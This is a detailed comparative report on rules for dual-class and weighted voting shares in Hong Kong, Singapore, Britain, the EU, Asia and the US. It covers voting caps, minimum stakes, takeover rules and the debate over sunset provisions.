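The change to the minimum stake partly tightens the rule. The old rule let the exchange accept any stake below 10% if it was valuable enough, while the new one sets a floor of 5% for such exceptions. But exceptions are now available to companies worth just over HK$40 billion, whereas the old example of a large enough company was one worth HK$80 billion.

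HKEX made its proposals to compete with New York. It wrote in its consultation paper that Chinese companies listing outside the mainland usually choose between Hong Kong and the United States, and that it aimed to "minimise regulation as a factor" in that choice. To assess the effect of its rules, HKEX looked at 62 companies from Greater China and Southeast Asia that had listed in the United States with unequal votes since April 2018 and had not listed in Hong Kong. All of them met HKEX's ordinary financial tests.

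Of the 62 companies, 29 had voting structures that Chapter 8A did not allow. Of these, 26 gave some shares too many votes. Seventeen had more than ten and up to 20 votes per share, and nine had more than 20, including one with 100. Another 18 had acceptable structures but were too small or had too little revenue. HKEX's breakdown by size implies that 11 of the 18 would pass the new thresholds.

The remaining 15 companies, which made up 47.6% of the group's market value, passed all the tests that HKEX applied but had still gone to New York. HKEX concedes that differences in regulation "may be a minor consideration for many" companies, which also consider the price they can get and where their earlier investors want to sell. Hong Kong shut out companies with weighted voting rights entirely until 2018. The 2026 changes let in somewhat more of them, but HKEX's own figures give little reason to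 expect a large shift from New York.

The July conclusions to HKEX's *Listing Framework Competitiveness Review* (2026) report that 90% of respondents supported the higher ratio and 90% supported the lower minimum stake. However, 39 of the 73 responses came from law firms, professional bodies and industry associations, while three came from investment firms and three from retail investors. The results therefore reflect the views of those who bring companies to market more than those of investors.

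### A 5% stake with 51% of the votes

Three respondents objected to the combined effect of the higher ratio and the lower stake. In a company worth HK$80 billion with 100 shares, a founder might own five shares with 20 votes each while outsiders own 95 with one vote each. The founder would then have 100 of 195 votes, or 51.3%. HKEX accepted the calculation and described this as the most extreme case its rules would permit. It replied that the founder's HK$4 billion stake would still be enough to align the founder's interests with those of other shareholders. Opponents answered that a stake's high value does not make up for its small percentage, especially when share prices are volatile or falling.

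Which side is right depends on how private benefits of control grow with company size. Suppose a decision would give the founder a private gain of HK$100 million but reduce the company's value. A founder with 5% of an HK$80 billion company gains overall if the company loses less than HK$2 billion, or 2.5% of its value. For a founder with 10% of an HK$40 billion company, the threshold is HK$1 billion, which is also 2.5%. Both stakes are worth HK$4 billion, so an outside investor risks the same percentage loss at either company.

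HKEX's argument therefore holds if private benefits stay about the same in absolute terms as companies grow. This is plausible for a founder's salary or use of the company jet, but much less so when a founder has the company buy another of the founder's businesses, because a larger company can pay more. Shareholders of the HK$80 billion company would then be less well protected.

The HK$4 billion test applies only on the day of listing. After that the founder can sell shares, and the higher voting ratio matters more than the lower minimum stake. With ten votes per share, a founder can sell down to a 9.1% stake before losing the majority of votes, while with 20 votes per share the stake can fall to 4.8%, which is below the new minimum.

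Some respondents asked for regular disclosure of the gap between founders' voting power and their stakes, and one suggested a minimum stake after listing. HKEX replied that a continuing minimum could be counterproductive, because it would preserve the founders' control at its original level. This is a good objection to a rule forcing founders to keep their shares, but it doesn't apply to a rule that would end their extra votes once their stake fell below a floor.

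Opponents also feared that 20 votes per share would become standard for companies large enough to qualify. HKEX doubted this because ten is still the most common number in the United States, where exchanges set no cap. Its sample of 62 companies partly supports this view. More than half had a ratio of ten or less, but at least 26 had higher ratios, so demand for more votes is probably stronger among the companies Hong Kong hopes to attract than among American companies in general.

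The lower size thresholds drew a different complaint. International investors usually class a company worth less than US$1 billion as small, which includes one worth HK$6 billion, and small companies get less attention from analysts and have thinner trading. HKEX pointed out that HK$6 billion is still well above the HK$4 billion that the most demanding ordinary test requires. But being large by Hong Kong's entry standards does not mean that outsiders watch a company closely.

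A few respondents proposed that the higher ratio come with a sunset provision after five to ten years, or with periodic one-share, one-vote ballots on whether to keep the structure. HKEX rejected both proposals. It argued that its rules already end weighted voting rights in cases such as when the holder dies or leaves the board, and that mainland China, Singapore, Britain and the United States impose no time limit on individual holders. The comparison with competing markets does not show whether a time limit would help shareholders.

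HKEX can reject any structure it considers an "extreme case of non-conformance with corporate governance norms." It said it would consider a high ratio and a small stake together. It has not defined an extreme case, but says it may do so through published decisions on individual applications. HKEX might therefore reject the 51% example even though it complies with the written limits.

### Singapore's rules

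Singapore's exchange, SGX, changed its rules for much the same reason as Hong Kong's. The football club Manchester United had dropped a planned Singapore listing and gone public in New York with dual-class shares. In 2016 SGX's independent listings advisory committee approved the idea of admitting companies with such shares. Tan, in *SGX's first DCS listing is a letdown*, recounts that the committee's chairman, Gautam Banerjee, said an exchange without a hinterland needed a competitive edge, but also that he could not think of a suitable applicant. Mak Yuen Teen, an accounting professor at the National University of Singapore, thought the plan made SGX look desperate.

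SGX launched its framework on 26 June 2018, eight weeks after Hong Kong's took effect. SGX intended it for companies whose founders need money to grow quickly but still want to be able to carry out a long-term strategy (SGX, 2018).

Singapore has no special size threshold for dual-class companies. They must meet one of the ordinary listing tests in SGX's *Mainboard Rules*, which include a market value of S$300 million with some operating revenue, or a yearly pre-tax profit of S$10 million with a three-year record. SGX must also find the company suitable for a dual-class listing, though the company doesn't have to be innovative. WongPartnership's *SGX introduces Primary Listing Framework for Dual Class Share Structures* lists the factors SGX may consider, among them the company's plans for fast growth, its track record and what the intended super-voting shareholders have contributed.

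SGX requires a company to name its super-voting shareholders at the IPO, and each must be a director. But it may also let a group of people or an entity hold the super-voting shares, represented by one "responsible director." Members of the group can transfer shares to each other and appoint a new responsible director when the old one dies or retires. A founding family could therefore keep its extra votes for generations, which Hong Kong's rules do not allow.

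No share may carry more than ten votes, and the company cannot raise the number after listing. There is no minimum stake. This makes little difference to a founder who wants a majority of the votes, which takes almost 10% of the equity anyway, but it lets a founder with only 5% of the equity keep 34.5% of the votes.

As in Hong Kong, ordinary shareholders in Singapore must have at least 10% of the votes, and holders of 10%, counting one vote per share, can call a meeting. Under Rule 730B of SGX (2018), each super-voting share carries only one vote on seven matters. Five closely match Hong Kong's list. The other two are delisting and a reverse takeover, in which a listed company buys a business so large that the deal transforms the company or hands control to the business's owners. These are sensible additions because both can leave investors holding something quite different from what they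 bought.

Singapore requires independent directors to chair the audit, nominating and remuneration committees and to make up a majority of each. It does not require a separate committee to monitor the voting structure.

In Singapore, a listed company can issue more super-voting shares only alongside ordinary shares, in transactions such as a rights issue, bonus issue or share split, and only after shareholders pass a special resolution. SGX (2018) also prohibits any corporate action that increases the super-voting class's proportion of total votes. Hong Kong's equivalent rule is based on the class's proportion of shares, so Singapore's rule is closer to what investors care about.

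In Singapore, a super-voting share becomes an ordinary one when its holder transfers it outside the permitted group, or when the responsible director leaves the board for any reason and the group does not appoint a replacement. Unlike in Hong Kong, the other shareholders can waive the conversion. They vote on a one-share, one-vote basis, and the holder, the proposed recipient, the director and their associates must abstain. Investors who trust a founder's chosen successor can let the successor keep the extra votes. Neither jurisdiction sets a time limit on super-voting shares.

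The 2018 limits are still in force, although SGX has made listing easier in other ways, such as cutting the profit test in October 2025. A larger change may come from the Global Listing Board, a joint route onto SGX and Nasdaq for companies with an Asian connection. SGX RegCo (2026), the exchange's regulatory arm, announced in April 2026 that it would adopt the board's rules. A&O Shearman's *MAS and SGX RegCo consult on a new Global Listing Board* (2026) lists conditions that include a minimum market value of S$2 billion and a single prospectus that follows American law, but it lists no limit on votes per share. Nasdaq sets no limit either, so founders may be able to sell shares to the Singapore public while keeping shares that carry more than ten votes each. *SGX's first GLB IPO must have strong presence in South-east Asia* (Lim, 2026) reports that the first listing on the board could come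 by mid-2027.

The table compares the rules for a company with its main listing on each exchange, as of December 2026.

| | Hong Kong | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum size | HK$20 billion, or HK$6 billion with HK$600 million in revenue | Ordinary listing tests, such as S$300 million with some revenue |
| Type of company | Innovative and growing fast | Any that SGX finds suitable |
| Who may hold super-voting shares | Individual directors | Directors, or a group or entity represented by a director |
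| Most votes per share | 10, or 20 if worth HK$40 billion or more | 10 |
| Minimum stake at listing | 10%, or 5% if worth HK$4 billion or more | None |
| Votes reserved for ordinary holders | 10% | 10% |
| Matters decided by one share, one vote | Five | Seven, including delisting and reverse takeovers |
| Independent oversight | Governance committee made up entirely of independent directors | Independent majority and chair on three ordinary committees |
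| Limit after listing | No rise in the class's proportion of shares | No rise in the class's proportion of votes |
| Death or departure of the founder | Ends the extra votes | Ends them, unless the group names a new director or other shareholders agree to a waiver |
| Time limit | None | None |

### The companies that came, and how they have behaved

Between April 2018 and the end of 2025, 31 companies with weighted voting rights listed in Hong Kong, 21 of them as primary listings. The entry tests kept these companies to 1.2% of all those on the exchange, but the companies made up 14.7% of its market value and had raised HK$418 billion, or 22.8% of all IPO money over the period.

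HKEX describes the conduct of companies with weighted voting rights (WVR) as good. It has never sent a warning letter to a WVR company or disciplined one for breaking the rules. Ordinary shareholders have never used their power to call a meeting, and the exchange has received no substantive complaint about disputes between them and management. Of the 15 companies that took a primary listing with WVR by the end of 2024, 13 still had founders with a combined stake of at least 10%.

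This record is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because it comes from an organisation that earns fees from listings and was arguing for looser rules at the time. Shareholders also have little reason to call a meeting when the founder can outvote them on most proposals, so their silence could mean that they are satisfied or that they have given up. And a company can comply with Chapter 8A and still have the problems that critics worry about most, such as a founder who stays too long. The figures on founders' stakes are more informative, because they show that most founders have not used their votes to keep control while selling nearly all their shares. But most of the 15 companies have been public for only a few years.

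HKEX's paper gives market values and trading volumes but doesn't compare the returns of companies with WVR to those of similar companies without them. It reports that Hong Kong's main index rose 27.8% in 2025, and links part of this rise to enthusiasm for Chinese AI after DeepSeek released its model that January. A rise across the whole index can't show whether weighted voting helped or hurt returns.

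Singapore has a much thinner record of dual-class listings. In early 2018 SGX's chief executive, Loh Boon Chye, expected a first listing soon after the rules were issued, according to Business Recorder's *Singapore Exchange to allow dual-class shares to boost listings*. SGX announced the first one in April 2020, almost two years after the rules came out. The company was AMTD International, a Hong Kong financial firm that already had its primary listing in New York.

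AMTD's structure would have broken SGX's rules for a primary listing. Its super-voting shares carried 20 votes each, and its parent company had 99.2% of the votes with 86.7% of the equity. SGX could accept it because secondary listings follow separate rules. A dual-class company with its primary listing in a developed market faces no extra conditions in Singapore beyond continuing disclosure (Conventus Law, 2017). SGX presented AMTD as its first dual-class listing, but because the listing was secondary, it did not test the 2018 safeguards.

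Tan blames the shortage of applicants on private equity, which had given companies such as the ride-hailing firms Grab and Gojek all the money they needed without the scrutiny of a listing. SGX's lack of formal guidance also suggests that it has had few cases to decide since. In 2018 it said it would publish guidance on which companies are suitable for dual-class shares, but HKEX noted in March 2026 that SGX had still not done so. Singapore has had too few listings to show whether its limits protect investors or how companies under them perform.

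## What have Britain, the European Union and other markets tried?

Britain went from tight limits on dual-class shares to very loose ones in less than three years. In December 2021 its market regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), began allowing companies with unequal voting shares into the top tier of the London Stock Exchange, provided the extra votes lasted only five years and applied to very few decisions. No company used this option, and in July 2024 the FCA dropped most of the conditions. The EU now requires its members to allow dual-class shares on their more lightly regulated markets, while India, South Korea and mainland China have each set their own limits.

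### Britain's takeover shield

Until 2024 the London exchange's main market had two tiers. The premium tier had stricter governance rules, which in practice kept out companies with unequal voting rights. Companies on the standard tier could allocate votes among their shares as they liked, and the retailer THG, the delivery firm Deliveroo, Oxford Nanopore and the payments firm Wise listed there with dual-class shares. A government-commissioned review partly blamed the listing rules for a fall of about 40% since 2008 in the number of companies listed in Britain.

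The FCA's *Listing Rules (Primary Market Effectiveness) (Dual Class Share Structure) Instrument 2021* (2021) opened the premium tier to shares with up to 20 votes each. Votes beyond the first counted only when shareholders voted on removing the holder from the board, or on any matter after an outsider had acquired more than half the votes. Only directors or their heirs could hold the shares, and the arrangement lapsed five years after listing.

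This worked mainly as a defence against takeovers. Suppose a founder owns five of a company's 100 shares and a bidder buys 60 of the others. The bidder then has 60% of the votes, which activates the founder's extra votes. The founder now has 100 of 195 votes, or 51.3%, and the bidder has 30.8%. The bidder owns most of the company but cannot outvote the founder, so a sensible bidder would negotiate with the founder first.

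The founder had much less protection from the existing shareholders. They could not remove the founder from the board, but they could replace every other director, and the new board could appoint a different chief executive. Reddy (2024) argued in *The UK and dual-class stock-lite* that founders of fast-growing companies would want more protection.

The FCA's *Primary Market Effectiveness Review* (2021) argued that the five-year limit gave a founder enough time to adapt to public markets and guarded against permanent control. A company that wanted longer could ask its shareholders to approve a move to the standard tier. Thirty respondents to the consultation supported the plan, while about eight doubted that it would attract companies.

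No company ever adopted the structure, according to Reddy's *From Dual-Class Shares-Lite to Full Fat*, which calls it "a glorified five-year takeover blocker." Founders clearly did not want the package, but it is unclear from this whether the time limit or the narrow voting rights put them off. They also had an easy alternative, because the standard tier of the same exchange offered full voting control with no time limit. Some companies that listed there still accepted time limits after negotiating with investors, so the time limit was probably not the whole problem.

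### What Britain allows now

In May 2023 the FCA proposed merging the two tiers. The proposal would have let founders use their extra votes on nearly everything, with no cap on votes per share, but only for ten years and only while they remained directors. The FCA called the ten-year limit the most important safeguard for minority shareholders, but had dropped it by December. The FCA's *Primary Markets Effectiveness Review* (2024) announced the final rules, which took effect on 29 July 2024 with no time limit for individuals.

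Investors overwhelmingly opposed the change. They wanted a time limit or, failing that, a vote in which ordinary shareholders could decide whether to keep the structure. The FCA replied that founders would see such a vote as little different from a time limit and might avoid London because of it. It also argued that investors who dislike the terms can refuse to buy at the IPO, although some investors had told it that they have too little influence at that stage to change them. The FCA added that the extra votes are naturally limited by the holder's lifespan, since holders generally cannot transfer them, but that limit could be 50 years away for a founder who lists a company at 35.

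The current rule, the FCA's *UKLR 5.4 Constitutional arrangements* (2024), sets no maximum number of votes per share and no minimum stake. Anyone who was a director, employee or investor when the company first applied to list may hold super-voting shares. Eligibility depends only on their role at that time, so a founder who later leaves the board can keep the votes. Hong Kong does not allow this, and Singapore normally does not. An amendment in April 2026 changed the rule's terminology but not these conditions.

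The ten-year limit still applies to institutions, such as venture capital funds, because they have no natural lifespan. It runs from the company's first listing. A trust or company that exists solely for one individual is exempt, as is a state that controls the listed company.

This remaining limit can strengthen a founder's control, because the founder's percentage of the votes rises when a fund's extra votes expire. The same thing happens when a fund sells super-voting shares that convert on sale.

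Extra votes do not count on a few matters, which A&O Shearman listed when the FCA proposed the rules: leaving the exchange or changing listing category, employee share schemes, issuing certain shares at a discount of more than 10%, and the company's dealings in its own shares. The election of independent directors has weaker protection. If one holder has at least 30% of the votes, both the shareholders as a whole and those independent of that holder must approve an independent director. But if the independent shareholders refuse, the company can hold another vote after 90 days that needs only a majority of all votes, so a founder with a majority can override them.

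The 2024 reform also abolished the vote that independent shareholders used to have on large deals between a company and its controlling shareholder. Directors with no interest in the deal must still approve it, and an outside adviser must confirm that it is fair. The FCA had found only 19 such votes at premium-listed companies from 2017 to 2022, and shareholders usually approved the deals. It acknowledged that the prospect of a vote might have deterred companies from proposing other deals.

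Reddy has favoured looser rules on dual-class shares since 2019, but objects to removing this protection at the same time. American investors can more easily sue a controller who takes advantage of them, while British investors relied more on the listing rules. The objection is strong because a founder with a very small stake can now control a British company, and bears little of the loss if the company makes a bad deal with them.

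### When a founder's votes disappear

When a founder's extra votes end, the other shareholders' percentages of the vote rise, and a large shareholder can pass 30% without buying anything. This creates a problem under Rule 9 of Britain's Takeover Code, which normally requires anyone who acquires 30% of a company's votes to offer to buy all the other shares. The same duty applies when a holder between 30% and 50% increases its percentage.

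Suppose a founder owns 10 of a company's 100 shares, each carrying ten votes, and a pension fund owns 32 of the 90 ordinary shares. The fund has 32 of 190 votes, or 16.8%. If the founder's shares convert to ordinary shares, the total falls to 100 votes and the fund has 32% of them. Rule 9 could then require the fund to bid for the other 68 shares.

The Takeover Panel, which runs the Code, changed it to deal with such cases from 4 February 2026. Davis Polk's *UK takeovers* (2025) explains that the outcome depends on why the shares converted. If the founder died or resigned, the Panel will normally excuse the fund from bidding, unless the fund bought shares when it had reason to expect the event. If a time limit expired, the fund must normally bid, because it could have known the date in advance.

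The Panel can also excuse the fund in advance, even when a time limit triggers the conversion. The company must consult the Panel before the IPO and state in its listing document the highest percentage of votes that the fund would hold after conversion. The fund may lose this protection if it buys more shares later. An investor who buys after the IPO should therefore calculate its share of the votes as if the founder's extra votes had already gone. In this example, it could safely hold 29 shares but not 32.

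The new rules also cover takeovers that would convert the founder's shares. A bidder in a standard takeover offer needs more than half the votes, and in these cases it must now have them both before and after conversion. If holders of 60 ordinary shares accept but the founder refuses, the bidder fails because it has only 31.6% of the votes before conversion. If only the founder accepts, the bidder has 52.6% before conversion but 10% after it, so it also fails. To succeed, it needs both the founder's shares and at least 41 of the ordinary shares.

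### The European Union's directive

EU member states have long differed on unequal votes. Sweden permits dual-class shares, while French companies can give double votes to shareholders who have held their shares for more than two years. Directive 2024/2810, adopted in October 2024, requires every member state to let a company adopt multiple-vote shares, the directive's term for super-voting shares, when it seeks to join a multilateral trading facility. These venues have lighter rules than the main stock exchanges, and many of their companies are small. States may also allow such shares on their main markets, but the directive does not require them to.

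The shareholders must approve the structure by a qualified majority, a threshold above one half that national law sets. Each state must also limit the effect of the extra votes in at least one of two ways. It can cap the number of votes per share, though the directive sets no level for the cap. It can also require major decisions to have a qualified majority of the votes and of either the share capital or each affected class of shares.

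The difference matters most for founders with small stakes. If a founder owns 10 of a company's 100 shares and has 30 votes on each, while the other shares carry one vote each, the founder has 300 of 390 votes, or 76.9%. That is enough to change the company's constitution alone if doing so takes two-thirds of the votes. It would not be enough in a state that also required two-thirds of the capital, because the founder has only 10% of it. But the capital requirement does not apply to electing and dismissing directors, so the founder would still choose the board. A cap of ten votes per share would reduce the founder's voting power to 52.6%, which is still enough to choose the board.

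The directive lets states add further protections, such as ending the extra votes after a fixed time, when the shares are transferred or when a particular event occurs. Because none of these is compulsory, a state could comply while letting founders keep control indefinitely.

The deadline for national laws was 5 December 2026. The EU's three largest economies had changed their laws before the directive existed:

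- Germany has allowed up to ten votes per share since December 2023. The extra votes end on a transfer, or ten years after listing unless shareholders extend them for up to another ten.
- France passed a law in June 2024 that limits multiple-vote shares at newly listed companies to ten years, with one possible extension of up to five.
- Italy raised its maximum from three votes per share to ten in March 2024, with no time limit.

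The directive leaves much for member states to decide. Germany and France set an end date for a founder's control, for example, while Italy does not. These laws do not show how many of the 27 member states met the deadline.

### India, South Korea and mainland China

India's securities regulator introduced dual-class rules for technology companies in 2019. The rules limit the votes per share and cap the founders' combined voting power at 74% when the company lists. With ten votes per share, founders reach that cap when they own about 22% of the equity, so those with larger stakes must accept fewer votes per share.

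South Korea's limits, set out in a statute on venture companies, took effect in November 2023. A founder can receive super-voting shares only while the company is private, and only if outside investment has reduced the founder's stake to below 30% or means the founder is no longer the largest shareholder. The shares can last up to ten years, but they expire three years after the company lists if that comes sooner.

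Mainland China's limits vary by exchange, according to HKEX's 2026 review of its own rules. Shanghai and Shenzhen have conditions much like Hong Kong's, including that super-voting shareholders together hold at least a 10% stake and that other shareholders have at least 10% of the votes. The Beijing exchange, which serves smaller companies, specifies no maximum voting ratio.

| | India | South Korea | Shanghai and Shenzhen | Beijing |
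|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most votes per share | 10 | 10 | 10 | No specified cap |
| Eligible holders | Founders with executive posts at technology companies | Founders of private venture companies whose stakes outside investment has diluted | Directors who contributed materially to the company, or entities they control | No specific rule |
| Time limit | Five years after listing, with one extension of up to five | Ten years, or three after listing if sooner | None | None, unless the company sets one |
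| Earlier end | Death, resignation or transfer | Death, transfer or leaving the board | Death, transfer, leaving the board or a change of control | Events such as death, transfer, a change of control or a shareholder vote to end the structure |
| Matters on which extra votes do not count | Include independent directors, auditors, founders' deals with the company and winding-up | Include directors' pay, auditors, dividends and dissolution | Constitution, voting rights, independent directors, auditors, mergers and dissolution | The same, plus delisting |

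The matters on which founders lose their extra votes vary between markets, which affects founders' private benefits of control. India removes the extra votes when shareholders vote on a founder's own dealings with the company, and South Korea does so for votes on directors' pay. Shanghai and Shenzhen do so mostly for votes on the company's structure and on the people who monitor its managers.

### Which limits survive competition

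Regulators competing for listings have been quickest to relax the limits that reduce a founder's power while the founder is still in charge. Britain dropped its five-year limit and its cap of 20 votes per share, and Hong Kong doubled its cap for large companies. In both places, competition from New York was part of the case for the change. Rules that end the extra votes when the shares are sold, or suspend them for a few decisions, have lasted better. They have little effect on a founder who plans to stay, and many American companies voluntarily end the extra votes when the shares are sold.

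Some countries still have time limits, however. Germany and France adopted theirs in laws meant to attract growing companies, and India and South Korea have stricter ones. One likely reason for the difference is that the German, French and Korean limits are part of company law, so a company from one of these countries cannot avoid them just by listing abroad, while British and Hong Kong listing rules bind only the companies that choose those exchanges.

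Founders can still avoid their home country's company law by incorporating elsewhere. Coupang, an online retailer that operates mainly in South Korea, has an American parent company, which listed in New York in 2021 with 29 votes on each of the founder's shares. A law South Korea passed later would have allowed at most ten votes per share, for no more than three years after the listing.

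## Do sunset provisions end founder control when they should?

No American law or exchange rule makes a founder's extra votes expire, so how long they last depends on the company's charter. A sunset provision is a charter term that turns super-voting shares into ordinary ones on a set date, on an event such as the founder's death, or when the founder's stake falls below a set level. Most dual-class companies in the United States now have some kind of sunset, but few have a time limit. Large investors have campaigned since 2018 for a mandatory limit of seven years. Some companies that adopted a time limit voluntarily have tried to postpone it.

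### How the extra votes end

A time-based sunset converts a founder's high-vote shares on a fixed date, regardless of the founder's performance. Groupon set the date five years after its IPO, Fitbit twelve, Zoom fifteen and Workday twenty. A distant date may do little to limit founder control. *The Problem of Sunsets* (Fisch and Solomon, 2019) notes that Workday's founders were 71 and 46 when it went public in 2012, so they will be 91 and 66 when the sunset takes effect. A charter can also attach a condition to the date. Pinterest went public in 2019 with 20 votes per founder share and a seven-year sunset, but the sunset applies only to holders who have sold more than half of their IPO stake, so a founder who keeps more than half can keep the extra votes after the seven years end.

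An event-based sunset usually ends a founder's extra votes when the founder dies, becomes incapacitated, leaves the company or transfers the shares. These triggers fit the standard defence of founder control, since a founder who has died or left no longer has a vision to protect. But a healthy founder who stays and keeps the shares never triggers them, and the definition of incapacity can be narrow. Lyft's charter treats a founder as disabled only if a medical condition prevents "any substantial gainful activity" and will probably cause death within a year or last at least that long. A founder too ill to run Lyft but able to do an easier job would keep the votes.

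The media companies Viacom and CBS had no such protection. Sumner Redstone controlled both through a family company that held 80% of the votes, and he kept control in his nineties, when he reportedly could no longer speak coherently. His daughter tried to use his voting power, the two boards resisted, and both chief executives had left by the time the fights ended. Some charters, including those of Facebook and Snap, go further and let founders leave super-voting shares to their heirs.

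An ownership-based sunset, also called a dilution sunset, ends the extra votes when the founder's shares, or all the super-voting shares together, fall below a set fraction of the company. The thresholds range from 5% to 25%, and just over half are 10%. If the founder's shares carry ten votes each, a 10% threshold hardly changes when the founder's majority ends, because a majority requires 9.1% of the equity anyway. But it does stop the founder from keeping just under half the votes after that. A founder with 9% of the equity would have 49.7% of the votes without the sunset and 9% with it. The threshold matters more when the super-voting shares carry more votes. Mark Pincus, the founder of the games company Zynga, had 70 votes per share and could have kept a majority with 1.4% of the equity.

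An ownership-based sunset is meant to let a founder keep control only while holding enough stock. But the company can also keep the founder's percentage up by buying back ordinary shares. Suppose a founder owns 11 of 100 shares and loses the extra votes below 10%. Selling two shares would leave the founder with 9% and end the extra votes. If the company first buys back 12 ordinary shares, the founder can sell the same two and still own 9 of 88 shares, or 10.2%. A shareholder of the marketing-software company Semrush similarly alleged that a buyback would delay the sunset and let the co-founder Oleg Shchegolev regain a majority of the votes with the company's money. In *Chirag Mody v. Steven Aldrich* (Delaware Court of Chancery, 2025), the judge let the claim proceed without deciding whether it was true.

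### How common each kind is

*Sunrise, Sunset* (Winden, 2018) was the first systematic study of sunset provisions, covering 139 dual-class companies. About 35% had an ownership-based sunset, 35% (with some overlap) had one triggered by the founder's death, incapacity or departure, and 18% had a time limit. Only two of the companies had a time limit before 2010, but 32% of those that went public from 2010 onward did.

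Minerva Analytics, a firm that advises investors on how to vote, published a larger count in November 2025. *Dual Class* (Jenkins, 2025) quotes its main results. Of 259 US companies with unequal votes, almost four-fifths had at least one sunset provision, and 120 (46%) had an ownership-based one. Only 24 had a time limit, and six of those limits fell within the seven years that investors prefer. However, the quoted passage also counts 28 longer limits, of eight to 50 years, so the true total may be 34. Either way, at most 13% of the companies had a time limit, and about 2% had one of seven years or less.

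The drop from Winden's 18% does not show that time limits are becoming less common, because the two samples differ and a company leaves this kind of count once its time limit takes effect and its votes become equal. ISS Corporate's *Dual Class Share Structures* found that the number of Russell 3000 companies adopting sunsets rose between 2015 and 2022.

The Semrush dispute suggests that Minerva's summary is too generous in calling time-based and ownership-based sunsets the most effective because controlling shareholders cannot avoid them. Outside shareholders also have little chance of adding a sunset after the IPO. *The Dual-Class Debate* (Minerva Analytics, 2025) reports that proposals to end unequal voting at Alphabet, Meta and UPS won significant support in 2025 but failed, largely because insiders held so many of the votes.

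### The case for a mandatory time limit

Bebchuk and Kastiel made the best-known argument for a time limit in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017). They accept that founder control may be worth having at the IPO, but argue that its benefits tend to fade and its costs to grow. A founder who understood the market at 30 may not understand it at 60. Founders also usually sell stock over the years, so they bear a smaller share of any loss they cause.

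Shareholders cannot rely on founders to give up control once it becomes harmful. Suppose a founder owns 10% of a company worth $10 billion, and equal voting would raise its value by $1 billion. The founder's share of that gain is $100 million. If the private benefits of control are worth $150 million to the founder, the founder will refuse to give it up, and the other shareholders will miss out on $900 million. If the founder's stake falls to 5%, the founder will refuse even if the private benefits are worth just over $50 million.

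In February 2018, Robert Jackson, then an SEC commissioner, reported his staff's study of 157 dual-class IPOs from the previous 15 years, 71 with sunset provisions and 86 without. Seven or more years after their IPOs, the companies without sunsets traded at a significant discount to those with them, according to IR Impact's *SEC’s Jackson rejects permanent dual-class stock* (2018). Fisch and Solomon add that the gap began to open two years after the IPO. Jackson concluded that exchanges should stop listing companies whose unequal voting rights could last forever, an arrangement he compared to royalty.

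The comparison is weak evidence for a fixed date. Companies choose whether to adopt a sunset, and those that do may be better run in other ways. Oxford Law Blogs (2018) objected that Jackson's staff changed their statistical method after publishing the results and did not release a new data appendix, although Jackson reported that the findings held up. It added that data starting in 2001 could provide very little evidence about heirs, since hardly any had taken over yet.

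Another problem with using Jackson's result to support a seven-year limit is that most of the 71 companies he counted with sunsets probably had event-based or ownership-based ones. CII, the association of large investors, knew of only about two dozen companies that had listed with time limits by 2018. Event-based or ownership-based sunsets are even more likely to have been the majority among companies that had been public for at least seven years, since time limits were so rare before 2010. His finding may well show that companies with some sunset did better than those with none, but it is little evidence of whether a date works better than a threshold.

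In October 2018, the Council of Institutional Investors (CII) petitioned the NYSE and Nasdaq to require a time limit on super-voting shares at newly listed dual-class companies. It cited Bebchuk and Kastiel's article in support, according to *The Undesirability of Mandatory Time-Based Sunsets in Dual Class Share Structures* (2019), a reply to that article. Under the proposal, super-voting shares would convert to ordinary shares within seven years of the IPO, unless a majority of the outstanding shares in each class voted to extend them for up to another seven years. In that vote, each share would carry one vote and the classes would vote separately, so the founder could not outvote public shareholders.

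Because the threshold is based on outstanding shares, unvoted shares count against an extension and make it harder to win. If holders of 80% of the ordinary shares vote, the extension needs 62.5% of the votes cast.

Neither exchange adopted the limit. CII has also drafted federal legislation to impose one, and it repeated its demand in a letter to SpaceX, *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (Council of Institutional Investors, 2026). SpaceX went public the same month without a time limit.

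### Is a fixed date arbitrary?

Fisch and Solomon, who take no position on whether dual-class shares are good for investors, argue that if control becomes harmful because the founder has sold most of their stock, fallen ill or left, the charter should respond to those events, and that a set number of years is a poor substitute. The time limits they list range from three to twenty years and seem unrelated to how long each founder's plan needs. Even five years of protection is too long if the plan was bad from the start, while a drug company may need six to fifteen years to bring one product to market. Estimates of when dual-class companies lose their early advantage in value also vary across studies, from about six to eleven years after the IPO.

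This is a good objection to automatic conversion after seven years, but CII's milder proposal would let shareholders who still trust the founder vote by year seven to renew the founder's control. The plan therefore depends on outside shareholders voting sensibly, and Fisch and Solomon give two reasons to doubt that they would.

They argue that outside shareholders have a conflict of interest, because voting against an extension gives them valuable control of the company. Suppose outsiders own 90% of a $10 billion company, and taking control is worth $300 million to them, perhaps because a future bidder would have to pay a premium to everyone instead of just the founder. They would gain from rejecting the extension unless the founder's continued control added more than $333 million to the company's value, since they receive only 90% of that increase. So they might reject a founder who adds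 2% to the company's value, but this bias would rarely remove one who adds much more, such as 10%.

Fisch and Solomon also ask why investors who could not judge a founder's vision at the IPO should be able to judge it later. They concede that investors would have seen the company's results by then, but argue that the decision concerns its future plans. This argument is convincing for a company still losing money on one long project. It is less convincing for a company that has launched several products, since seven years of results should help investors tell a good manager from a lucky one.

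### How a deadline changes behaviour

A founder who knows when control will end may try to profit from that control beforehand. Fisch and Solomon's examples include taking excessive risks, giving good opportunities to another of the founder's companies, and selling the control block at a premium that other shareholders do not receive. The temptation increases as the date approaches, a problem that John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, calls a "sharp cliff."

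A deadline could also make founders work less hard in the early years. In the model in *The Dynamic Trade-Off of Dual-Class Shares* (2026), shareholders cannot commit to keeping a founder after the hardest work is done. Founders who expect to be replaced put less effort into things that are valuable only at that company. Secure control solves this problem, but ending it too early would bring it back.

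An extension vote, by contrast, gives a founder who wants another seven years a reason to treat outside shareholders well as the vote approaches. The prospect of abruptly losing control has the strongest effect on founders who expect to lose the vote. There are too few cases to show which of these effects is larger. Ownership-based sunsets also distort behaviour by encouraging founders to keep more stock than they would like or to support buybacks that the company does not need.

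Fisch and Solomon are right that every dual-class charter should address a founder's departure and death. They cite the founders of Facebook and Google as still creating value long after their companies' IPOs. But in December 2019 Google's founders, Page and Brin, gave up their executive posts at its parent company and kept their votes. Their control would have ended under a sunset tied to those posts, but not under a time limit that shareholders had recently renewed.

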